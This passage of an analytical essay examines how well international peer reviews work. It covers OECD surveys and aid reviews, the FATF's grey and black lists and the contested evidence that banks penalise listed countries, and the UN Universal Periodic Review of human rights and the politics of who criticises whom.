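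The individual countries also give the argument little support. Mexico had only a precautionary credit line, which the IMF reserves for countries whose policies it considers sound. Ireland and Iceland, whose banks had collapsed, adopted no more than countries not in crisis.

Edwards also compared the OECD with the IMF. About 40% of IMF programmes between 1992 and 2004 broke down permanently, so the OECD's adoption rate of over half looked impressive for an organisation with no money to withhold. But the two percentages measure different things, because a programme can break down after the borrower has met most of its conditions, and a recommendation can count as adopted after a government has done only a small part of it.

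Bergh, Dackehag and Rode (2017), in *Are OECD Policy Recommendations for Public Sector Reform Biased against Welfare States?*, examined what governments did afterwards rather than relying on the OECD's account. They measured how much reform the OECD thought each country needed and checked whether this explained later changes in social spending and welfare entitlements. It did not, except possibly for slight cuts to entitlements under right-wing governments. Social policy is only one of the subjects in an economic survey, and an especially contentious one, so this result doesn't refute the 52% figure. But it suggests that a government can follow many recommendations without changing what it spends on welfare.

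### Who examines the aid donors

Even a perfect record of follow-through would mean little if governments could choose friendly examiners. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2024), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where, and Why?*, tested whether this happens in the Development Assistance Committee, the group of donor governments that runs the OECD's aid reviews. They studied the choice of examiners from 1962 to 2020 and of countries for field visits from 1994 to 2020.

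The secretariat proposes the two examiners, but the committee works by consensus, so a donor could object and lobby for an ally. A conference draft of the study, *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?* (2022), compares the pair that served in each of 516 reviews with every other pair of members that could have served, to find what distinguished the pair that did. Ten candidates, as in 1962, make 45 possible pairs, and 28 make 378.

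The researchers found no good evidence of political favouritism in the choice of examiners. They checked whether examiners resembled the donors under review in their UN General Assembly votes, the ideology of their governing parties and the role of markets in their economies. Pairs of examiners were more likely to serve if at least one was a donor of similar size to the one under review, as the secretariat's guidelines suggest. The guidelines also bar EU states from examining the EU's own aid, and the researchers found only two exceptions.

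According to the published study, the bureaucratic process drives the choice of examiners. The evidence against favouritism is stronger than the evidence that the guidelines decide who serves. Several of the criteria, including geography, made no measurable difference, and most of the pairs were not predictable from the rules. The choice may also matter too little to donors for them to lobby, since the secretariat drafts the report and a friendly examiner has limited influence. By contrast, states make the recommendations themselves in the UN's human rights reviews, and researchers have found that they go easier on their allies.

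Donors have more influence over where the examiners go. Under the committee's guidance, the donor typically proposes three countries that receive its aid, and the review team picks one. The 2022 draft reports that former colonies of the donor were more likely to get a visit, even after the researchers allowed for how much aid they received. Being a former colony added about four percentage points to a country's chance of a visit, compared with an average chance of no more than about 3% among recipients. The published version puts less weight on this result and says the choice of countries largely follows the guidelines, with some room for donors' preferences.

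Iannantuoni and colleagues noted that review teams often visited Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania but seldom or never visited Afghanistan, India and Iraq, which received more aid. *Which countries does the OECD Development Assistance Committee (DAC) talk about...?* (2025), an article in *World Development*, reports that the text of the reviews also typically underrepresents countries that receive aid for strategic reasons. Readers can have some confidence that the examiners were not chosen to flatter the donor, but less that they saw a fair sample of its work. The 2022 draft left it to later research to establish whether visits to former colonies lead to kinder reports.

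Donors do seem to value the reviews. Ashoff (2013), in *50 Years of Peer Reviews by the OECD's Development Assistance Committee*, judged that they had proved useful for quality assurance and mutual learning, and noted that donors outside the committee had asked for reviews of their own. These donors must have expected to gain something, though the Dutch case shows that it could as easily have been backing as advice.

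### Slow influence through ideas and officials

Schäfer doubted that such procedures could move a reluctant government. He argued that governments choose them mainly to protect their own powers, because they can agree to a review without fearing its consequences. He allowed that reviews might work where governments already supported the goals, but then a joint procedure might not be necessary. But Dutch officials already favoured school tests and still found the OECD's support for them useful.

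For evidence of results, Schäfer relied on Armingeon and Beyeler's *The OECD and European Welfare States* (2004), which brought together studies of 14 countries. They found that the OECD's recommendations were very consistent but seldom effective, and thought they were consistent because they were seldom effective. Presumably an adviser whose advice is seldom followed has little reason to adapt it to local politics. But they suggested that the OECD still has influence, because it builds communities of experts who share a view of a problem and guide policy over the long term.

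Porter and Webb (2007), in *The Role of the OECD in the Orchestration of Global Knowledge Networks*, took this reply further. They describe two mechanisms, socialization and domestic empowerment. Through socialization, officials who work with the OECD come to see certain policies as what a modern, market-friendly state does. Through domestic empowerment, the same officials can cite their foreign colleagues' support in disputes with other parts of their own government.

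Porter and Webb thought learning played a smaller part, even though it should be easiest to find here. Their example was the OECD's Jobs Strategy, a set of recommendations for reducing unemployment. Countries applied it unevenly, and where employment improved, the cause could have been EU advice or an economic upswing. They inferred that the strategy's results probably weren't what convinced governments to follow it. That inference is a little hasty, since weak evidence often persuades people, and some governments probably wanted the reforms anyway.

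Slow influence is also hard to trace to its source. In 1975 the OECD asked eight economists to explain why high inflation and stagnation had occurred together, and in their 1977 report they urged governments to concentrate on inflation and regulate less. Many governments later did, but as Porter and Webb acknowledge, the report followed a shift already under way among macroeconomists. Finance ministries could therefore have picked up the same ideas by hiring recent economics graduates.

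There is better evidence that the OECD affects what governments discuss. Schäfer noted that in August 2004 Germany's main television news programme made the OECD's survey of the country its second item and broadcast reactions from the government and the opposition. Browes and Verger cite a survey of 37 country representatives to the OECD, in which 29 said that its recommendations on school assessment and accountability had influenced national reforms. Those answers also cover the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, which attract far more attention than its reviews, and the respondents work with the organisation.

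Such answers can show where officials found an idea, or whose authority they used to support it, but not whether the reform worked. The Dutch interviews link the review to money and extra hours for early childhood education, but researchers would have had to test the children to find out whether they learned more.

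## The Financial Action Task Force and its grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime, and against the financing of terrorism. It reviews how well countries apply the standards and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. If a country does badly in a review, foreign banks may become slow to handle its payments or stop handling them, whereas a government loses no money by ignoring the OECD's advice about its schools. Scholars and officials commonly explain the FATF's influence by this market enforcement.

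The lists certainly get governments' attention. It is much less certain that banks and investors do what the governments fear.

### From evaluation to removal

The G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, set up the FATF in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug profits. Its members later extended its work to terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most countries now belong either to the FATF or to one of nine regional bodies that use the same standards. The founders preferred peer review and shared research to punishment, and the FATF published no list of offenders until 2000. The current listing system dates from about 2010.

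*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), describes the steps of a mutual evaluation, the FATF's name for a review. The secretariat fixes the timetable at least six months before the visit. It typically assembles a team of five, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. The team spends about ten working days in the country. The FATF's members discuss the report in plenary at least 27 weeks later. In the meantime, the team and the government work through the draft and settle what disagreements they can. The plenary considers both sides' views but decides the wording itself.

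The assessors judge whether a country has the laws and institutions that the standards require (technical compliance) and whether these work in practice (effectiveness). The term "effectiveness" is a little misleading, because a country can earn a good mark when its banks report suspicious payments and its prosecutors follow them up, even if criminals launder no less money.

The fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. It puts more weight on effectiveness than earlier rounds did. Lagarda and Verastegui think countries may find this harder, and they are probably right, since a parliament can pass a law in a month but a police force may need years to learn to trace money through a chain of companies.

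The FATF puts a country on its grey list, officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, when the country has serious weaknesses and has committed to resolving them within an agreed time (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). It updates its lists every February, June and October.

*Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026) describes the whole process for one country, from listing to removal. The FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to an action plan covering bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 the FATF decided that the government had substantially completed the plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last, and the FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

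A two-year stay is fairly short. The median was three and a half years among the countries that Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) studied. The final visit makes it harder for a government to leave the list by passing laws without applying them.

### What the lists ask of banks

The black list, officially the list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action, contains only three countries. The FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which means making their own banks restrict or end business there. For Myanmar it asks for enhanced due diligence, with banks checking more closely who their customers are and where the money comes from, in proportion to the risk.

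The FATF asks for much less when it grey-lists a country. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to include the listed countries in their risk assessments, but notes that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on them.

| List | Jurisdictions after the plenary of 30 October 2026 | What the FATF asks |
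|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Governments should make banks restrict or end business |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Banks should take the risk into account |

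The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October the FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco and Bulgaria, which had been on the list since 2023. It added none, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), so 18 remain. The FATF also warned that it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar, and unspecified next steps against Vietnam, if they had not made progress by February 2027.

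The FATF cannot give orders to banks, so the legal effect of a listing depends on each government. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American firms to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies. The Government of Bermuda (2026) advised firms to take appropriate action on grey-listed countries, which might include enhanced due diligence where the risk was high. British law used to require enhanced checks for both grey-listed and black-listed countries. Since 30 June 2026, it has required them automatically only for black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), although firms must still apply them wherever they find a high risk.

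These national rules make it harder to tell how much of the enforcement comes from the market. If a British bank held up a payment from Kenya in 2025, it may have done so because the law required extra checks rather than because it thought Kenya risky. Studies that use data from before the change may therefore measure the effects of both the law and banks' own judgment. If grey-listing drives away less British business from now on, the earlier harm probably came more from the law than from the market.

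### Morse's result and the missing countries

A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments by itself. It keeps an account with a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent, which moves the money for it. If the correspondent decides that the country has become too risky, or that checking its payments costs more than the business is worth, it can delay them, charge more or close the account without any government ordering it to.

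Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) made the best-known case that this happens. She argued that the FATF's lists give banks credible information about risk, so countries that compete for foreign money suffer financially for staying on them. In her quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, banks' cross-border liabilities, roughly what banks owe to counterparties abroad, fell when the FATF listed a country.

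Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis. Lagarda and Verastegui cite their work as a warning that results in this field depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing.

At first they got the same answer, estimating the effect of listing at −0.157 on a logarithmic scale, a fall of about 14%. They thought this was very large, because the median fall in bank liabilities during the recession of 2007 to 2009 was about 10%. They then looked at which countries the result came from.

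Morse's model controlled for seven other influences on banking, including inflation, economic growth and public debt. If a country has no figure for one of these in a given quarter, the software drops all of that country's data for the quarter, including its banking data. This is common practice, but the listed countries' records had so many gaps that only ten of the 47 stayed in the analysis. The number of observations, each covering one country in one quarter, fell from 3,288 to 656.

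Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug gives her 47 patients headaches, but she leaves out the 37 who skipped a question about diet. If people who fill in forms carefully also get more headaches, she can learn little about those 37 from the ten who remain.

Case-Ruchala and Nance checked whether something similar had happened. When they dropped the seven controls but kept the same 656 observations, the estimate barely moved, to −0.148. They then added back the quarters that had been excluded because data on the controls were missing, which increased the sample to 2,680 observations. The estimate shrank to −0.029, equivalent to a fall in liabilities of less than 3%, and was no longer statistically significant. When they restored the controls and filled the gaps with statistical guesses, they found a small rise in liabilities, which wasn't significant either.

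They then extended the list of cases to 2020 and looked at portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid. They found no significant effect on any of these with the method they trusted most, which compares newly listed countries with countries the FATF never listed.

Listing may still do harm. With that method, the estimate for quarterly bank liabilities was about −0.10, with a range of uncertainty from −0.43 to +0.23, and Morse's −0.157 is well inside that range. The simpler analysis of 2,680 observations is precise enough to exclude a fall of 14%, but it does not account for inflation, growth or debt. Many of Case-Ruchala and Nance's groups of newly listed countries were very small, and they claimed only that a systematic financial impact is hard to justify from the data.

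### Payments and capital flows

Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) looked for harm in payments, using monthly data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, they found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, but found no consistent change in the payments those countries sent. Correspondent banks wary of a country could well produce this pattern, because they would mostly be deciding whether to pass money on to local banks.

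Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that foreign direct investment fell after grey-listing, though by very different amounts in different countries. But the FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors with or without a listing. This selection effect may explain some of the fall, even though countries do not choose to be listed.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of grey-listing from other influences on the flow of money. They assembled quarterly data on 86 countries, of which the FATF had grey-listed 45 at some point. To decide which other influences to allow for, they used a procedure that searches a large set of candidates and keeps those that help to predict either the flow of money or the listing itself. Researchers usually make this choice by hand, and can end up choosing the influences that give a striking result. Lagarda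 and Verastegui also looked for a sudden drop in the quarter when the FATF published its decision, reasoning that a country's slow decline would not cause one.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP around a grey-listing. Inflows dropped suddenly by 1.2–1.4% of quarterly GDP at publication, so banks had not fully adjusted beforehand, even though an evaluation gives them ample warning. When the FATF removed a country from the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows came back. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that a correspondent bank can close an account quickly but takes much longer to open a new one. The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

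This is probably the best evidence so far that grey-listing costs countries money, but it has weak points. The effect on banking inflows was not statistically significant when the model controlled only for permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes over time. It became significant after Lagarda and Verastegui added further controls, including US interest rates. That is puzzling, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, and the model already controlled for anything that affects all countries alike. Adding controls can also change which countries stay in the analysis, as it did in Morse's study. Lagarda and Verastegui repeated their analysis on a common set of countries and quarters and report that the main findings held, though the estimates were noisier.

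To illustrate the amounts, suppose that a country has an annual GDP of $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter, that its banks owe $3 billion abroad, and that it receives 100,000 bank payments a quarter.

| Study | What it measured | Change after listing | In the invented economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse, as Case-Ruchala and Nance reproduced it | Amount that banks owe across borders | Down about 14% | $420 million less |
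| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% | 7,000 to 10,000 fewer payments a quarter |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Money flowing in during a quarter | Down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP | $130 million to $260 million less a quarter |

The percentages have different bases, so ranking the studies by them would be misleading. The 14% is a share of accumulated debt, the 7–10% refers to the number of payments, whatever their size, and the 2.6% is a share of quarterly GDP. If the invented country lost $200 million a quarter, a recovery of 40–70% would return $80 million to $140 million of it after removal from the list. Multiplying the quarterly loss by the time a country spends on the list would also be wrong, because Lagarda and Verastegui measured the average change only within three quarters of the listing.

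Their data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived through money transfer shops, informal dealers or stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. If so, the figures overstate the country's loss. The FATF would also have gained less, because its list would have pushed money out of the banks, where investigators can follow it most easily.

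### What banks look at

The statistical dispute would matter less if researchers knew how banks use the lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who had worked on money laundering controls in government, at large banks, or at companies that check customers for banks. They did only seven interviews, almost all with people at Western institutions, but those are the ones that would have to do the enforcing.

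Judging by the interviews, banks learn little from a grey-listing that they don't already know. A compliance officer in an earlier study said that his bank screened customers against 35 pages of lists, with twelve titles on each page, or about 420 in all. Banks can also buy detailed information about individual customers. One interviewee demonstrated software that traced the business links between an exiled dictator of the Gambia and a particular house in Maryland. The fact that a customer comes from a grey-listed country is very crude information by comparison.

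The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes a questionnaire that banks use to assess one another. It has 107 questions, nine of which refer to the FATF. None asks whether the bank deals with countries on the FATF's lists.

Lagarda and Verastegui give a different account, in which many banks load the official lists into automated systems, so a new listing changes how the software treats that country. A payment that would have gone through in seconds may then have to wait for an employee to examine it, which costs much more.

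Both accounts could be correct. Case-Ruchala and Nance asked mainly how banks choose investments and customers, while Lagarda and Verastegui described what happens to payments. A list could have little influence on whether a bank accepts a customer and still delay that customer's transfers. A large correspondent bank's records of the payments it stopped in the weeks before and after a listing would do much to settle the question, but banks seldom share such records with researchers.

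### Laws passed and laws applied

Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states that had criminalized terrorist financing. Case-Ruchala and Nance did not re-examine this result, so even if their criticism is entirely right, the lists may still have led governments to pass these laws.

One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a listing concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Morse later found that industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines joined officials in pushing for reform because they feared a listing. This fear gave reformers there a strong argument and powerful allies, which looks like domestic empowerment as much as market enforcement.

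Direct American pressure accounts for some of the rest. Nauru, a Pacific island state that had sold banking licences freely, gave in after the FATF listed it, but the United States had separately cut it off. Most listed countries never face such pressure, so Nauru's case is weak evidence of what listing alone achieves.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran an experiment to test whether firms obey the FATF's standards once the laws are in place. They posed as clients from around the world and sent firms requests designed to arouse suspicion. In some messages, chosen at random, they mentioned the FATF's rules while asking for a service that would break them. Many firms offered to help, and mentioning the FATF made no significant difference. Firms in the leading financial powers, the FATF's main supporters, were among the least compliant.

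Case-Ruchala and Nance treat these experiments as evidence about banks, but one of the published studies is about anonymous incorporation, or setting up a company whose real owner stays hidden. That makes it less direct evidence about banks than they imply. The FATF's standards also cover hidden ownership, however, and the results show how far practice could fall short of rules that governments had endorsed.

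The ratings the FATF gives are also low. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying that assessors had given low ratings to 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries. Some of these governments may be pretending to comply while doing little about illicit money, as Azinge-Egbiri argued of governments in sub-Saharan Africa. But a country with three trained financial investigators and no working company register would probably get low ratings too. The 84% figure doesn't distinguish pretence from lack of capacity, and it excludes richer countries, where a shortage of staff would be a weaker excuse.

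There is also some evidence that countries changed their practices as well as their statutes. Thomson attributed the October removals to Monaco seizing more property suspected of coming from crime, Bulgaria improving its money laundering investigations, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo getting better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing. This evidence is not independent, however, because the FATF was judging action plans that it had negotiated and supervised.

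None of the studies measures whether criminals launder less money after a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their findings concern banks' behaviour, not the amount of crime.

### The lists as a "rational myth"

Case-Ruchala and Nance found governments that reformed after their countries were listed, but no evidence that money had left first, as supporters of market enforcement would expect. They concluded that the belief in financial harm is enough by itself to prompt reform, and called the system a "rational myth".

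The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt procedures because these look rational and gain them approval, and that few people then check whether the procedures work. The FATF has trained assessors, a handbook of nearly 200 pages and published ratings, so it is reasonable to suppose that banks act on the results. A finance minister who believes this reforms the law to avoid a listing, and ministers elsewhere take the reform as proof that the threat is real.

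On this view, the FATF can publish lists without tracking their effect on a country's finances, governments can pass laws without making banks obey them, and banks can adopt the recommended routines without checking whether anything changes. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare this with OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which governments treat as able to set the world oil price although research suggests it can't.

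The argument explains much, including how laws could spread so widely while practice lagged. But it depends on the harm from listing being absent or much smaller than governments think, and Lagarda and Verastegui's results cast doubt on that. It also has trouble accounting for threats that work. Suppose ten countries receive bad evaluations, and only five of them depend heavily on foreign banks. Those five hurry to reform and avoid the list. The FATF lists the other five, their banks lose little, and a researcher finds no effect, even though the threat was real for the countries that reformed.

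Case-Ruchala and Nance reply to a version of this objection. They argue that the harm depends on decisions by banks, while governments are the ones who reform in anticipation of a listing. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because governments' early reforms still determine which listed countries banks can react to. Lagarda and Verastegui's finding that open economies lose the most makes the problem more serious.

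Governments may also fear things other than the market. Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge that states may comply because they expect the United States or another financial power to punish them. A grey-listed government may also worry about the black list, whose consequences are not in doubt. Any of these fears could lead to the same laws, and a government may act on all of them without knowing which is best founded.

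### Costs for poor countries and charities

If the harm is real, it falls mainly on the countries least able to bear it. Developing countries and small financial centres have made up most of the grey list since 2010, and the current list includes Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. Their governments need the same kinds of specialists as those of rich countries, often while dealing with war or its aftermath. The FATF's action plan takes staff away from other work, and some governments hire consultants to prepare for an evaluation.

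Research on foreign aid is divided in the same way as research on banking. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) found that grey-listing was associated with lower official aid and less lending by international development banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance found a similar fall in World Bank aid in one of their models, but it disappeared when they used the method they considered more reliable.

Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap poor countries in a cycle of superficial compliance while harming their economies. If so, listing makes the FATF's aims harder to achieve, because a government that loses foreign income has less to spend on investigators and regulators. Lagarda and Verastegui found that recovery was incomplete, which suggests that some of the economic harm continues after a country has done everything the FATF asked and left the list.

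The FATF has begun to respond by agreeing at its October 2026 plenary to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). These countries will be able to start with the reforms likely to achieve the most. This is a concession to the management view of compliance. The FATF says it will not change the standards, but it is unclear how long a country with very few investigators could put off meeting the harder ones.

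Charities can suffer because they often send money to places such as Syria and Yemen, and cautious banks prefer to refuse such payments. The FATF recognises this danger. When it asked for enhanced checks on Myanmar, it said they should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money that migrants send home. But it has no power over a bank that finds it cheaper to turn a charity away than to examine each transfer.

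FATF standards and reviews can strengthen reformers against their opponents, but governments can also use them against their critics. In December 2020 Turkey's parliament passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction that gave the interior ministry wide powers to inspect associations and suspend their officials. The government presented the law as a response to the FATF's evaluation, and Amnesty International accused it of exploiting that evaluation to target civil society. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021.

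## The UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights

The Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights record of every UN member state roughly once every four and a half years. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, has run it since 2008. Other governments make recommendations in public, and the government under review chooses which ones to accept. A government that does badly has less to fear than one facing the FATF's grey list, because the Council gives it no score and banks don't hold up its payments.

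The Council replaced an older commission in 2006. Kofi Annan, then the UN's Secretary-General, had complained that states joined the commission to shield themselves from criticism or to criticise others. He hoped that peer review of every country would make the UN's work on human rights less political. All UN members took part in the first cycle of reviews. However, governments still do the reviewing, and their alliances and quarrels influence how they do it.

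### How the review works

The reviewers work from three documents and don't visit the country. The documents are a report by the government, a compilation of UN bodies' findings by the UN's human rights office, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and other organisations.

The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for a session of three and a half hours. The delegation has 70 minutes to speak, and the other states share 140. Any UN member may make recommendations, whereas the OECD's aid committee appoints two examiners for each review. About 105 states usually make recommendations, which gives each about 80 seconds to speak. The figure of 105 comes from Gianni Magazzeni, who ran the UN office for the review until 2023 and wrote the foreword to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026).

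Afterwards the government either accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, the diplomatic term for declining. It may wait until a later meeting of the Council to decide. Accepting a recommendation creates no legal obligation, but the government agrees to answer for its progress at the next review. In each of the first three cycles, governments accepted about three-quarters of the recommendations they received.

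Little happens officially between reviews. The Council encourages governments to report on their progress halfway through each cycle, but Lane counted only 89 states that had done so at least once in three cycles, 26 of them every time. The workload has also grown, from an average of 111 recommendations per state in the first cycle to 210 in the third.

### What the 48% measures

The best-known figure for the review's success comes from *Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that promotes the review. It reported that 48% of first-cycle recommendations, and 55% of those that states had accepted, had "triggered action" within two and a half years.

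To get these numbers, UPR Info asked governments, campaign groups, UN agencies and national human rights institutions in 165 countries to comment on 20,452 recommendations. It received more than 800 submissions from campaign groups and other civil society organisations, but only 30 progress reports from governments. Respondents commented on 11,527 of the recommendations, or 56%. The 48% is a share of those 11,527.

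The true share of recommendations that governments acted on could be anywhere from 27%, if they did nothing about those UPR Info could not assess, to 73%, if they acted on all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the unassessed recommendations probably differ from the others. Campaigners tend to comment on subjects they follow, and a government may do more when somebody is following the subject.

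UPR Info suggested that its figure might be too low, because campaigners judge governments more harshly than governments judge themselves. That is plausible, but the mix of respondents also varied between countries. All four kinds of respondent commented on Kenya, but only campaign groups commented on the United States, so a comparison of the two countries would partly reflect who replied.

UPR Info judged that governments had fully implemented 18% of the recommendations and partially implemented 30%. Its definition of "partially" was generous, requiring only that a government had taken some action. As UPR Info acknowledged, almost any measure will qualify if a reviewer asks for "further steps" on education.

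Many recommendations would require governments to do very little. Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, devised a way to sort them by their verbs. The table leaves out his smallest category, which includes requests that a government seek assistance or share its good practices.

| What reviewers asked for | Example | Governments accepted (first cycle) | Action by mid-term |
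|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a policy | Keep advancing in the fight against torture | 95% | 64% |
| Take general action | Take further steps on access to health care | 82% | 52% |
| Consider a change | Consider alternatives to detaining migrants | 60% | 47% |
| Take a specific action | Commute all death sentences | 56% | 35% |

The acceptance rates Lane compiled cover all first-cycle recommendations, while the last column covers only those that somebody commented on. Still, governments were most likely to accept and act on requests to continue what they were already doing. A government can get credit for acting on such a request without doing anything new. This is a large part of why accepted recommendations led to action more often than noted ones, of which only 19% did.

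Lane compares UPR Info's count with a later one by the Universal Rights Group, a think tank. The later count covered 74 countries and found that governments had fully or partially implemented 68% of first-cycle recommendations. It used the reports that governments wrote for their second review, about four years after the first, so governments had more time to act and were assessing their own performance. For Latin America and the Caribbean, UPR Info put full implementation at 12%, while the Universal Rights Group put it at 53%. Two more years might explain some of that difference, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

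Lane averages the two studies, reasoning that campaigners and governments have opposite biases, and gets 33% of recommendations fully implemented and 25% partially implemented. But the biases may not be equally large, and the studies cover different countries at different times, so the combined average of 58% is no more reliable than either study's figure. Lane found no multi-country count for any later cycle, so these weak figures cover only recommendations that states made between 2008 and 2011.

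### A high rate with no effect

Even a perfect count would not show that the review caused any change. UPR Info's study opens with a list of success stories, but the timing of some of them raises doubts about whether the review caused them.

At Sierra Leone's review in May 2011, Slovenia recommended that the country ratify two conventions on child labour. Sierra Leone ratified both the next month. A government can rarely ratify a convention within weeks of the first suggestion, so Sierra Leone had probably already been preparing to do so, though the review may have helped set the date.

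Greece had its review in the same month. The United Kingdom urged it to build an asylum system that met EU standards, and UPR Info credits Greece with setting up a new Asylum Service by 2014. But the Greek parliament had passed the law creating that service in January 2011, four months before the review. That January, the European Court of Human Rights had also ruled against Greece over its treatment of an asylum seeker. The recommendation may have added some pressure to get the service running, but it can't have prompted the reform.

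China declined several recommendations on the death penalty in 2009, then abolished it in 2011 for 13 of the 68 crimes that carried it. UPR Info takes cases like this as a sign that even declined recommendations matter. They are at least as good a sign that governments have their own reasons for doing some of what reviewers recommend.

A hypothetical country could produce almost exactly the results UPR Info found even if the review had no effect on it. Suppose reviewers recommend 100 actions, 47 of which the government had already decided before the review to take. It accepts 43 of those 47 recommendations, along with 35 others that sound harmless and that it will ignore. It notes the other 22, including four that it plans to carry out but doesn't want to be seen doing at the request of foreigners. It then carries out the 47 it had planned and no others.

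| Government's response | Recommendations | Already planned | Carried out | Reported rate | Due to the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 78 | 43 | 43 | 55% | 0 |
| Noted | 22 | 4 | 4 | 18% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 47 | 47% | 0 |

Governments reportedly carried out 55% of the recommendations they accepted and 18% of those they didn't. This gap doesn't show that accepting a recommendation commits a government to act, because governments chose which ones to accept based on what they already meant to do.

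To detect an effect, a researcher would need to know what happened to similar measures that no state recommended. A list of these would not be hard to draw up, because campaigners ask reviewers to raise far more issues than fit into 140 minutes. If the invented government also carried out 47 of 100 comparable measures that were never raised in the review, the review added nothing. If it carried out only 30, the review might explain the difference of 17. Neither of the two large counts includes such a comparison.

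Lane makes the same criticism of other research. UPR Info later described ten cases of reform as "direct results" of the review, and another scholar took Nigeria's implementation of 45% of its recommendations as a sign that the review had contributed. Lane accepts that the review may have been the main cause in these cases, but points out that neither study proved it.

### Whose criticism governments accept

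There is better evidence on the narrower question of how a government's response depends on who is criticising it. In *The relational politics of shame* (2017), Terman and Voeten argued that politics could make criticism more effective as well as more selective. A government expects its enemies to attack its human rights record and can dismiss their criticism. A friend has little reason to offend the government, so its criticism is more likely to be sincere, and ignoring that criticism could damage a relationship the government needs.

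The study tested this on 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the review, covering 192 countries in the first cycle and 112 in the second. It measured how close two governments were politically by their votes in the UN General Assembly, and also recorded military alliances, arms sales and aid. Recommendations were graded from 1 to 3 by how much they demanded.

States choose whether to speak at a review, so studying only those that speak could give misleading results. Terman and Voeten therefore modelled first the decision to take part and then the severity of the participants' comments. A state's friends were more likely to speak at its review and were gentler when they did. When a reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to that of the state under review, the reviewer's recommendations were 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. Donors were also gentler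 with countries that received a large share of their aid.

In Tunisia's 2008 review, for example, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated the government on its performance. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called the country a model of democracy less than three years before an uprising drove out its president.

But friendly states do sometimes criticise each other. Terman and Voeten found 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind from military allies. They also found that, among recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects, governments were six percentage points more likely to accept one when the reviewer was one standard deviation closer to them in its UN votes. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. Governments were also about five points more likely to accept a recommendation from a state that sold them arms. The results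 for military allies and aid donors were less consistent.

The content of a recommendation still mattered much more than its source. Governments were 28 percentage points less likely to accept the most demanding recommendations than the mildest.

The six-point difference could also arise because friendly governments ask for easier things, rather than because they have more influence. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations within three grades of severity and eight broad subjects, but recommendations of the same grade can still differ in how hard they are to accept. A call to ratify a treaty and a call to abolish the death penalty can both get the top grade. A friendly government may know which demanding requests the state under review is willing to accept, and choose one of those. The state may also have asked for that recommendation, since governments have an incentive to arrange for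 sympathetic speakers before their session.

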